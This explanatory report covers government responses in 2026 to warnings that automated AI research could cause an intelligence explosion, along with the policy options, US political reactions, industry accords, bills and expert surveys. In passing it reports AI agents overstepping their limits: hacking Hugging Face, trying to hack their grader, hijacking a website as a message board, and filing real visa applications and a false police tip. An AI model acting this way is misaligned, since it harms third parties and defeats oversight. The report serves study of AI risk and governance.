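# Contested expert warnings and government inertia on AI acceleration

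## What is the warning, and what counts as inertia?

Companies that build artificial intelligence now use their own AI systems for much of the research that produces the next ones. If AI systems came to do most of that research, their capabilities could rise rapidly, because each better system would also be better at improving AI. This is usually called an *intelligence explosion*, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good described in the 1960s. In 2026 it became the subject of warnings to governments, some of them from the companies' own senior scientists, who asked for a slowdown, a deliberate reduction in how fast the most capable models improve. Other recognised experts reject these warnings or play them down. A government that hears both sides may carry on as before, but it is hard to establish whether the disagreement is the reason.

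### How AI research could speed itself up

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent account of the warning. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable models. The paper is therefore an example of the warning as well as an analysis of it.

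A researcher at such a company thinks of an improvement, writes code to test it, runs the experiment on specialised chips, reads the results and puts whatever worked into the next large training run. AI systems took over much of the coding first, and now launch and monitor experiments too. Because a company can run many copies of a model at once, each task that passes to AI adds to the labour available for research, which leads to more improvements. The next training run then produces a model that is better at research or cheaper to run, and the company uses it to help develop the one after that. This process, in which AI systems help build better AI systems that then do the same, is called *recursive self-improvement*.

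*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways the loop can strengthen. A gain in capability widens the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. A gain in efficiency gets more research out of the same computing power, or "compute", which is like adding more automated researchers. Once AI systems match human experts at research, at about today's running costs, one frontier developer's compute could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, by Chan and colleagues' estimate, compared with the thousands the companies now employ.

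Extra researchers don't guarantee faster progress, though. Ideas get harder to find, and computer hardware, farming and drug development have needed ever more people to keep advancing at the same rate. Economists express the balance between added effort and harder problems as *r*, the returns to research effort. When AI does all of the research, an *r* below 1 means that problems get harder faster than the automated workforce grows, so progress fades. At exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and above 1 it accelerates for as long as *r* stays there. Chan and colleagues take central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from earlier work on three subfields of AI. At those values, with no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so that a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

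"No other bottleneck" is a big assumption. Experiments use compute, and if they must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an explosion. It might if small experiments reliably show what will work at large scale. Nobody has settled which is true. A training run can also take three months or more, however capable the system that planned it. Models can generate their own practice material in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, but progress in biology may still depend on laboratory work. A few tasks that resist automation could also hold up everything else, though Chan and colleagues found no direct data on how likely that is. Their conclusion, which is much weaker than a forecast, is that the pathway is coherent and consistent with the evidence, and that productivity gains have not yet reached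 the level needed to trigger it.

The loop already operates in part. The most useful outside measurement is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR published it on 5 November after an 11-week study of the company's data and interviews with about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed some 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Both figures are uncertain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis of the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 times when the sample includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

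Even a solid doubling would not show that the loop can run by itself. To show that, AI progress would have to accelerate without growth in compute or human staff, and Anthropic was not holding either constant. People also still guide the agents' work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed a person to step in. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November the company's agents could finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

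Readers of the same evidence differ in how alarmed they are. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's report to argue that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. Anthropic was more cautious in its stock-market filing, writing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few months earlier, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had described full recursive self-improvement as "not inevitable".

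### What a government could do about it

Chan and colleagues worry about speed because defences take time. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. People who no longer do the research may lose the expertise to notice when a system has gone wrong. A state or company with a sudden lead could also escape the checks that rivals, courts and legislatures now place on it. The most direct remedy is to slow down. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

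Slowing development could mean a cap on how much capabilities may rise in a given period, safety conditions on further training, or a power to pause particular research jobs in data centres. This is difficult because a rule that restricts one model may leave the overall pace almost unchanged. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, the computing power assigned to that class of model fell by 59.2% in the following week, but other models absorbed about 85% of the computing power freed from Astra.

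A government could instead nationalise frontier AI development, which means owning it or controlling it directly. A minority shareholding falls well short of that. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, a news digest from June 2026, reported that senior Trump administration officials had discussed buying equity stakes in major AI companies. Such stakes might bring the public some of the profits without giving the state any say over training.

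Other governments were instead trying to speed up AI that month. Canada announced a C$500 million fund for its own AI firms, and the European Union planned to triple its data-centre capacity. Light regulation falls between slowing AI and subsidising it, and includes reporting duties, audits, or the voluntary testing of frontier models that President Trump set up by executive order. The last option is to change nothing. Governments combine these options freely, and a single measure can serve two purposes. Chan and colleagues warn that badly written rules could let a government slow every company except its favourite.

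### Drifting and deciding

*Government inertia* means continuing the policy in place before a serious warning because the government reaches no decision to change it. A government that was already subsidising data centres and continues to do so may be very busy, yet inert with respect to the warning. A government may also adopt voluntary safety testing without ever taking up the question of how fast AI should develop. Inertia can therefore be judged only in relation to a particular choice, and the choices that matter most here are slowing AI development and taking control of it.

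A government that decides to continue after considering the alternatives is not showing inertia, even though the resulting policy can be the same and may turn out to be unwise. Ministers might examine a slowdown and conclude that it would cost too much or let a rival take the lead. They might also choose to wait because they expect to know more later, a benefit economists call option value.

An outsider can tell a decision from inertia only by evidence that someone with authority raised the question, that officials compared alternatives and gave reasons, and perhaps that they set a date or condition for reviewing the decision. Trump's executive order left evidence of this kind. According to Transformer, the president pulled it at the last minute, and the chief of staff, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director then revived it against internal opposition. The same digest described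 a draft bill on AI safety that House Democrats were reluctant to support before the midterm elections and that Republican leaders also doubted. If a bill fails in that way, that would be inertia, because nobody has decided that the existing law is good enough, and expert disagreement would have had little to do with it.

The test is imperfect. When asked, officials have an incentive to describe unplanned inaction as strategy. Some deliberation is also secret, as were the details of how the voluntary testing would work, so a missing record does not prove that no one deliberated.

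### From warning to action

A warning has to pass through several stages before it changes policy, and it can fail at any of them.

| Stage | How it fails |
|---|---|
| Issued | Experts see worrying signs but never put a clear warning to anyone in government |
| Noticed | The warning misses the people with authority, or drowns among others |
| Believed | Officials hear it and doubt it, or cannot tell whom to trust |
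| Given priority | Officials think it may well be true but put other problems first |
| Turned into a decision | Officials want to act, but nobody can get a measure adopted |
| Carried out | The government decides, and then lacks the staff, money or powers to follow through |

Research on war supports roughly this chain. *Warning about war* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2020) compares how the United States, Britain, Germany and three international organisations handled warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. It treats a warning as an attempt to persuade, which succeeds if officials pay attention, change their minds and mobilise. *How to warn* (Meyer and Otto, 2016) objects that the older view, in which warnings are plentiful and leaders lack the will to respond, fails to distinguish signs of trouble from actual warnings. In some cases, then, the chain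 may have failed at its first step. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded* describes another suspicion behind the project, that scholars had overrated the quality of the warnings and underrated how hard it was for officials to know whom to believe.

*Predictable Surprises*, by Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, is about disasters that catch an organisation off guard even though it had the information to foresee them. Bazerman's *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* sorts the reasons for inaction into cognitive, organisational and political ones. West's *Best In Brief* summarises the matching remedy as a process of recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation. Recognition covers the early stages in the table, and mobilisation covers the late ones. Prioritisation is a separate stage and is especially likely to fail, because preventing a predictable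 surprise tends to mean making sacrifices now for a later benefit.

The idea of a predictable surprise fits a contested warning less well than Meyer and colleagues' approach does. It assumes that the necessary information was available, which critics of a contested warning deny. The label is also much easier to apply in hindsight. MDWiki's *Predictable surprise* requires only that some people know a problem is getting worse and will probably end in a crisis, and that decision-makers have not given it priority or have moved too slowly. Many false alarms must have seemed to fit that definition to the people who raised them. Meyer and colleagues start from the position of an official who hears several confident people contradict one another and does not yet know the outcome. That is closer to the position of a government warned about an intelligence explosion, although some of the people warning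 about AI also sell it, which is rarely true of people who warn about wars abroad.

### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that when recognised experts publicly reject or play down a warning, officials become less likely to believe it, and those who do take it seriously give it a lower priority, so a change of course never reaches the point of decision. At the belief stage, an official who can't judge the technical argument sees qualified people on both sides and suspends judgement. At the priority stage, the official may accept, say, a one-in-ten chance of disaster but still put the budget and the next election first, because those are certain and nobody will blame a minister for postponing something that experts still argue about.

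The claim is that if the same experts had agreed, with the same evidence, costs and political opponents, governments would have been more likely to slow AI development or take control of it, though they might still have refused.

Several kinds of evidence would count against the idea that expert disagreement causes government inertia. In experiments, people who read about divided experts might support action as readily as people who read about united ones. Historically, governments might have ignored agreed warnings about as often as contested ones. One ignored consensus would prove little, since governments can fail to act for other reasons, but a long run of them would suggest that agreement makes very little difference. Minutes and memoirs might show that officials believed the warning and put it at the top of the agenda, but were then blocked by a hostile legislature or some other veto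 point, a place in the system where someone can stop a change. If officials chose their course first and quoted the sceptics later, they were using the disagreement as an excuse. If policy stayed the same even after the experts came to agree, something else was preventing change.

All of these tests are hard to interpret because experts tend to disagree most when the evidence is thin, and thin evidence is itself a reason for caution. An official who does nothing may be responding to the weak evidence much more than to the disagreement. Separating the two requires cases where the evidence was strong but the public argument continued.

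## What did governments do after the 2026 warnings?

The United States entered 2026 with a firm policy of building AI faster than anyone else. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the policy through an action plan in July 2025, an executive order that December and the White House's legislative recommendations in March 2026. The policy's main goal was to win a race against China, partly by removing regulation. This was a sharp turn from President Biden's focus on risk and safety, but it came before the 2026 warnings. What the government did later in 2026 therefore counts as a change only if it departs from this policy.

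### Before September

The US government changed course slightly in June, when President Trump's executive order set up voluntary testing of frontier models. The order followed a renegotiation that Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reported in late May. Neither the testing nor the talk of equity stakes in June addressed how fast AI should develop.

On 23 July, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House of Representatives with four co-sponsors from both parties. The bill came seven weeks after a discussion draft, which is quick for Congress on any subject, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out. The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) states its purpose as federal oversight of the "development and deployment" of frontier AI, so its stated scope includes training as well as release. Large developers would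 have to publish a safety framework covering, among other things, whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The bill would also override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), which made it unpopular with some supporters of AI regulation.

Meanwhile, the companies' own tests were going wrong. A large group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and on 4 September Reuters revealed that other OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May and used it as a message board. Irwin (2026) found in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that lawmakers were occupied with other matters that week, and the Senate was in recess until 14 September. But Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial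 superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

### The calls for a slowdown

A few days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post went viral, and *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the start of a debate that dominated American technology policy for the rest of the month. Some of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

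By then, OpenAI was also calling for mandatory national safety requirements, including shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, made the call in a post described in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). He wrote that the company would support international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, "even if that means slowing the advancement of model ...".

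The most detailed proposal was *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026). It gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping build the next generation. The other is the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

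Amodei had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. The current models do show what can go wrong, so he now expected an extra year or two to be well worth having. "Pacing", as he uses the word, would not halt training. It would give companies time to make each model safe and outside evaluators time to confirm that they had done so. The plan has three steps:

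1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once and called on governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
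3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify that the other side complies.

A company can take only the first step alone, and Amodei wanted the law to make his competitors take it too. In the essay, he therefore both made a promise on his company's behalf and asked governments to act.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and matched the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but made no similar promises, according to Lau and colleagues. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta objected to a coordinated slowdown. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips developers use to train their models, was more reassuring, saying at the White House later that month that "trust and innovation are not in conflict."

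Some critics wanted more government action than Amodei did. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition made the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. Even if the concern was genuine, he saw these commercial interests as a reason not to let the industry regulate itself.

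### What officials said in reply

When reporters raised human extinction on 10 September, before the essay appeared, Trump said he had no concerns about it and was worried about failing to "win AI". He said the United States was about a year ahead of China. The day after the essay appeared, he said that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen, as Duster reported in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

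On 14 September Trump went much further in three posts on Truth Social. Edelson (2026), in *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*, quotes him describing a "sick conspiracy against AI and Data Centers" that made only China happy. He accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel" and told his readers not to "kill the Golden Goose". He wrote that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

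Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said the industry's fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. He ruled out a moratorium, saying the country would "lose our edge to China", and said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should." He did not address a problem Amodei had raised, that competitors who agree to limit their output may be breaking antitrust law. Within days, four paying subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on that ground. A company could still slow down alone, but it could lose customers to its rivals, which the plan's second step was meant to prevent.

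Republican leaders in the Senate were less dismissive but promised very little. John Thune, the majority leader, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and wondered aloud whether it would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, saw no solution ready for a vote and cited the tight timetable and other priorities. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said the question was whether the two parties could agree. Several senators told Roll Call that their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch on 15 September. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, rejected the word "hoax", which Trump had also used, but wanted regulation to begin with the industry.

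The Senate had several AI proposals to consider. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Other proposals included John Kennedy's bill for a "kill switch" to shut a model down, the Sanders ban, and Josh Hawley's testing bill. Senators expected none of these three to advance, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

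Supporters then tried to pass AI safety bills by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Republicans blocked two such attempts in September, including Mark Warner's on the 29th. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that under Warner's bill, an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable standards. Developers would give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was under imminent threat.

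Cruz objected. He said he shared the safety concerns, but he thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to address the patchwork of state laws, spoke of an economic and ideological race with China, and warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner". Some of these objections concern the bill's design and could be met by amending it. Under this procedure, one objection is enough to block a bill, so the bill's failure shows little about how many senators would have voted for it.

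Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, joined the criticism on 3 October, saying, "This alarmism without solutions by some of the AI community, that's not leadership" (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). This was wrong about Amodei's essay, which had offered a three-step plan. Bessent's reply to executives who wanted regulation was similar to Johnson's: "Well, then they should slow down." He too said the country could not lose its lead to the Chinese.

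The table below sorts these replies by the reasons the speakers gave.

| Reply | Divided experts | Motives of those warning | China | Economic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, 10 September | No | No | Yes | No |
| Trump, 13 and 14 September | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, the "Golden Goose" |
| Johnson, 15 September | No | No | Yes | No |
| Thune and Barrasso, 15 September | No | No | No | No |
| Cruz, 29 September | No | No | Yes | Only as part of the race |
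| Bessent, 3 October | No | No, though he faulted their conduct | Yes | No |

Almost every reply mentions China, but none mentions disagreement among experts. Johnson came closest when he called the fears overstated, which is a judgement about the evidence, but he cited no scientist who shared it. Politicians don't always give their real reasons in public, so the replies alone don't show whether the disagreement mattered to them.

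### From "hoax" to accord

The White House changed its tone within about two weeks. On 19 September Trump announced that he would create an "AI Force" and appoint an AI czar. He blamed Democrats for the rising concern and promised that his administration would "not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. At that point the AI Force had no stated task that would slow AI development.

OpenAI acted before the government did. On 25 September, after its agents had reached government websites in the United States and Australia, the company paused training of its most capable models. Three days later it announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. Lau and colleagues also note a report in The New York Times that OpenAI executives had earlier dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of testing to keep releases on schedule. The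 pause was costly and did slow one company, but no government had ordered it and OpenAI was free to end it.

The White House accord followed on 29 September. The signatories were Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk and Huang. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, goes through the four layers of control that it asks of companies:

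- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should keep models from breaking into outside systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
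- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text says it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but it creates no legal duty. Trump called the agreement morally binding. When a reporter asked why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

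The third layer resembles Amodei's first step, but a company can satisfy it with a periodic audit, without giving outsiders a desk in its offices. His second step, the limit on the rate of progress, has no counterpart in the accord, and all four layers could work perfectly however fast models improved. That may help explain how Zuckerberg and Amodei could both sign it two weeks after taking opposite sides on a slowdown. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility".

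Johnson, who had attended the White House meeting, promised "steady hands at the wheel" and further deliberation in Congress, but did not commit to a bill. Trump signed an executive order the same day telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

### A reporting duty and informal approval

The promised force appeared in early October as the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first test came on 8 October, when Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but found the real one when the copy failed to load. The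 department processed none of the applications. Police in Philadelphia said that an Anthropic model had also sent them a false tip about a homicide.

The task force responded on 9 October by saying that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. Its leaders told Axios in a statement, "This notification and remediation process is not optional." Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, note that the administration's approach had been voluntary until then, at least in name. The new requirement was the clearest departure from the existing course so far, and it came ten days after an accord that imposed no new requirements.

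The statement was also less than a regulation, since it cited no statute and named no penalty for a company that did not report. In mid-October the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling them. The duty to report applies once something has gone wrong, so it could give officials a much better record of failures without affecting how soon the next model is released.

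The administration may have gone further in private. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said that a bill requiring government approval before a model's release would in effect formalise "the Trump administration's current approach". If so, companies were already getting government approval that no law required. This fits Hawley's remark in September that the administration was doing some testing informally, and Trump's written statement that he had already stopped Amodei and others from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that a draft bill Anthropic was circulating could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was, which implies that the government had some means of doing so.

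It is much less clear how the approval works in practice, including whether officials have ever refused a model and what they would do if a company ignored them. It would still be the strongest control Washington held over AI, and it would rest on executive discretion. Delaying a release does not stop the company from using the model internally. This matters a great deal for the warning about an intelligence explosion, because in that scenario the important user of a new model is the laboratory that made it.

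### Deadlines and stronger bills

By October, some Republicans had become more open to legislation. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee on energy and commerce, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Democrats published several proposals before the November elections, partly because they feared Republicans would push through their own bill in the weeks before the new Congress sat. A deal on the bill from Thune and Klobuchar still seemed far off.

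In November, Amodei made his request more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which set out five elements for a law. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and host outside evaluators. The law would also limit speed so that recursive self-improvement could not run in full, and it would pace progress at the frontier. Amodei still rejected a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not get there first. Later that month, Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act, which added recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) connects the growing alarm in those weeks to the evidence that AI had sharply accelerated Anthropic's research.

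On 3 December the task force and the six companies added dates to the accord, which had none. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. But the accord is easier to check than it was in September, because a company that has no auditor in January will have missed a public deadline.

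The three main bills then before Congress would all do more. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations of advanced AI, with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. On that last point the FRONTIER Act had reversed itself since July. They differ in how much they prescribe and in how far they had got:

| Bill | Sponsors | Stage in early December | Distinctive feature |
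|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Discussion draft | With MONITOR, among the most comprehensive AI bills yet |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff | Newly introduced | A licence before any advanced model's release |
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Trahan | Revised in November | The least prescriptive of the three |

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI and MONITOR the strongest federal AI bills so far. In September, senators had doubted that even much weaker measures would reach a vote, so politicians had clearly become willing to publicly support a wider range of ideas, though neither bill had become law.

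### How far the United States moved

No federal measure required a slowdown. OpenAI paused voluntarily, and the accord, the reporting duty and the December deadlines all let companies set their own pace. Florida came closest to forcing a slowdown when it sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. California enacted laws in September to certify independent evaluators and register AI auditors, and in November it announced proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories.

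The federal government did not take control of development either. It bought no company under the accord and directed no training. If informal approval of releases works as Hashim and colleagues describe, it is a partial exception, because it gives officials a say over what reaches the public.

In its October statement, the sternest of the year, the task force still promised that "America will lead the world in Super Intelligence", though it added that innovation would never excuse compromising national security or public trust. The administration had come to treat models' misbehaviour as a security problem, but it had not accepted that AI was advancing too fast.

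Whether this was inertia depends on the branch of government. Trump, Johnson and Bessent all considered a slowdown, at least in public, and rejected it, repeatedly citing the race with China. That is closer to a decision to continue than to drift, although none of them described weighing the race against the danger or said what would change their minds. Inertia describes Congress better. Warner said he had not met a senator of either party who thought there was no need to act, and Cruz said he shared the concern, but the Senate still adopted nothing. Many senators seem to have believed at least part of the warning, and the chain from warning to action failed at the later stages of setting priorities and making decisions.

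### Britain, the European Union and China

Other governments responded mostly with testing, existing law and diplomacy. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had taken on "multiple fake identities" in a test. The European Union already had a binding AI Act, and its executive, the European Commission, called for global rules in September. But the Act's duty to report serious incidents fitted the new failures badly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that the Hugging Face attack probably fell outside the main definition of a serious incident, because the platform is not critical infrastructure under EU law and "property" seems to mean physical objects, none of which the agents damaged. The Commission has recognised the mismatch in its guidelines on AI models. Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed the risk of rogue agents with Bessent in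 New York in September, and the White House took steps that month towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. Trump said soon afterwards that he did not want an AI safety deal with China.

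## How far do AI experts disagree?

The American officials who rejected a slowdown in September 2026 talked about China and barely mentioned scientists, though they could easily have quoted one in their support. Shortly afterwards, Forlini (2026) interviewed Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, often described as computing's Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are both very worried.

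"Experts disagree" is too vague to be much use to a minister, though, because it runs together at least five questions:

- Will automating AI research make progress much faster?
- How soon could that happen?
- How likely are people to lose control of the resulting systems?
- Would a slowdown help?
- Who should impose it?

An expert can doubt that a sudden acceleration is likely and still want a way to stop one, or expect one within a year and think no government could enforce a pause.

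### Where the questions come apart

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement on automated AI research. They agreed that it was "hard to predict exactly how much this will accelerate AI progress" but that the world might need to buy time, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for doing so. An employee could sign without believing that an intelligence explosion was likely or that development should slow down yet.

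*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the researchers at frontier developers. Those answers are consistent, since an unlikely event can be an urgent risk if it would be bad enough. The two groups may differ because company researchers see more of the evidence, or because they work among colleagues who expect rapid progress. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults.

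Experts are also divided over a slowdown, but along different lines. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, who disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But that category includes people who would reject each other's policies. Amodei, for example, wants to slow down but opposes a complete stop.

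Some opponents of a pause object mainly to what enforcing it would require. On a DealBook panel in November, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in frontier training. According to Constantin's *DealBook AGI panel* (2026), Max Hodak, a brain-implant entrepreneur, replied that a ban would need "an exhaustive surveillance state". Hodak's objection does not depend on whether Hendrycks is right about the danger.

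Enforcement also depends on how many developers there will be. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts, most of whom thought AI governance was failing. But 46% expected the ability to build frontier AI to remain with a few actors in 2035, while 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. One or two governments could perhaps restrain a handful of companies, but not dozens of developers. China is a problem for either plan, since it had called the companies' proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

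The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) found that a majority of the national security specialists surveyed judged the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe to be at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership, even though such specialists might seem the most likely to put the race with China first. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey.

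### What the surveys measured

The AI Impacts project, led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences since 2016. It ran its latest survey in 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In the same year, a team at University College London asked a similar population a much more open question; *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives the results. The Forecasting Research Institute instead surveys the same panel of experts every month, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round from that spring.

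| Survey | Date | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 1,321 of the 2,778 researchers | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts | 2024 | 1,580 researchers | Chance of the same outcome | More than half gave at least 10% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June and July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |
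| Forecasting Research Institute | April and May 2026 | Experts on a standing panel | When most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists | Median 2050 |

The 10% figure comes from *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), which also reports that 72% of the 1,580 respondents wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Most of them were academics with no company affiliation. Alexander is not neutral about these numbers, having helped write *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid and dangerous progress.

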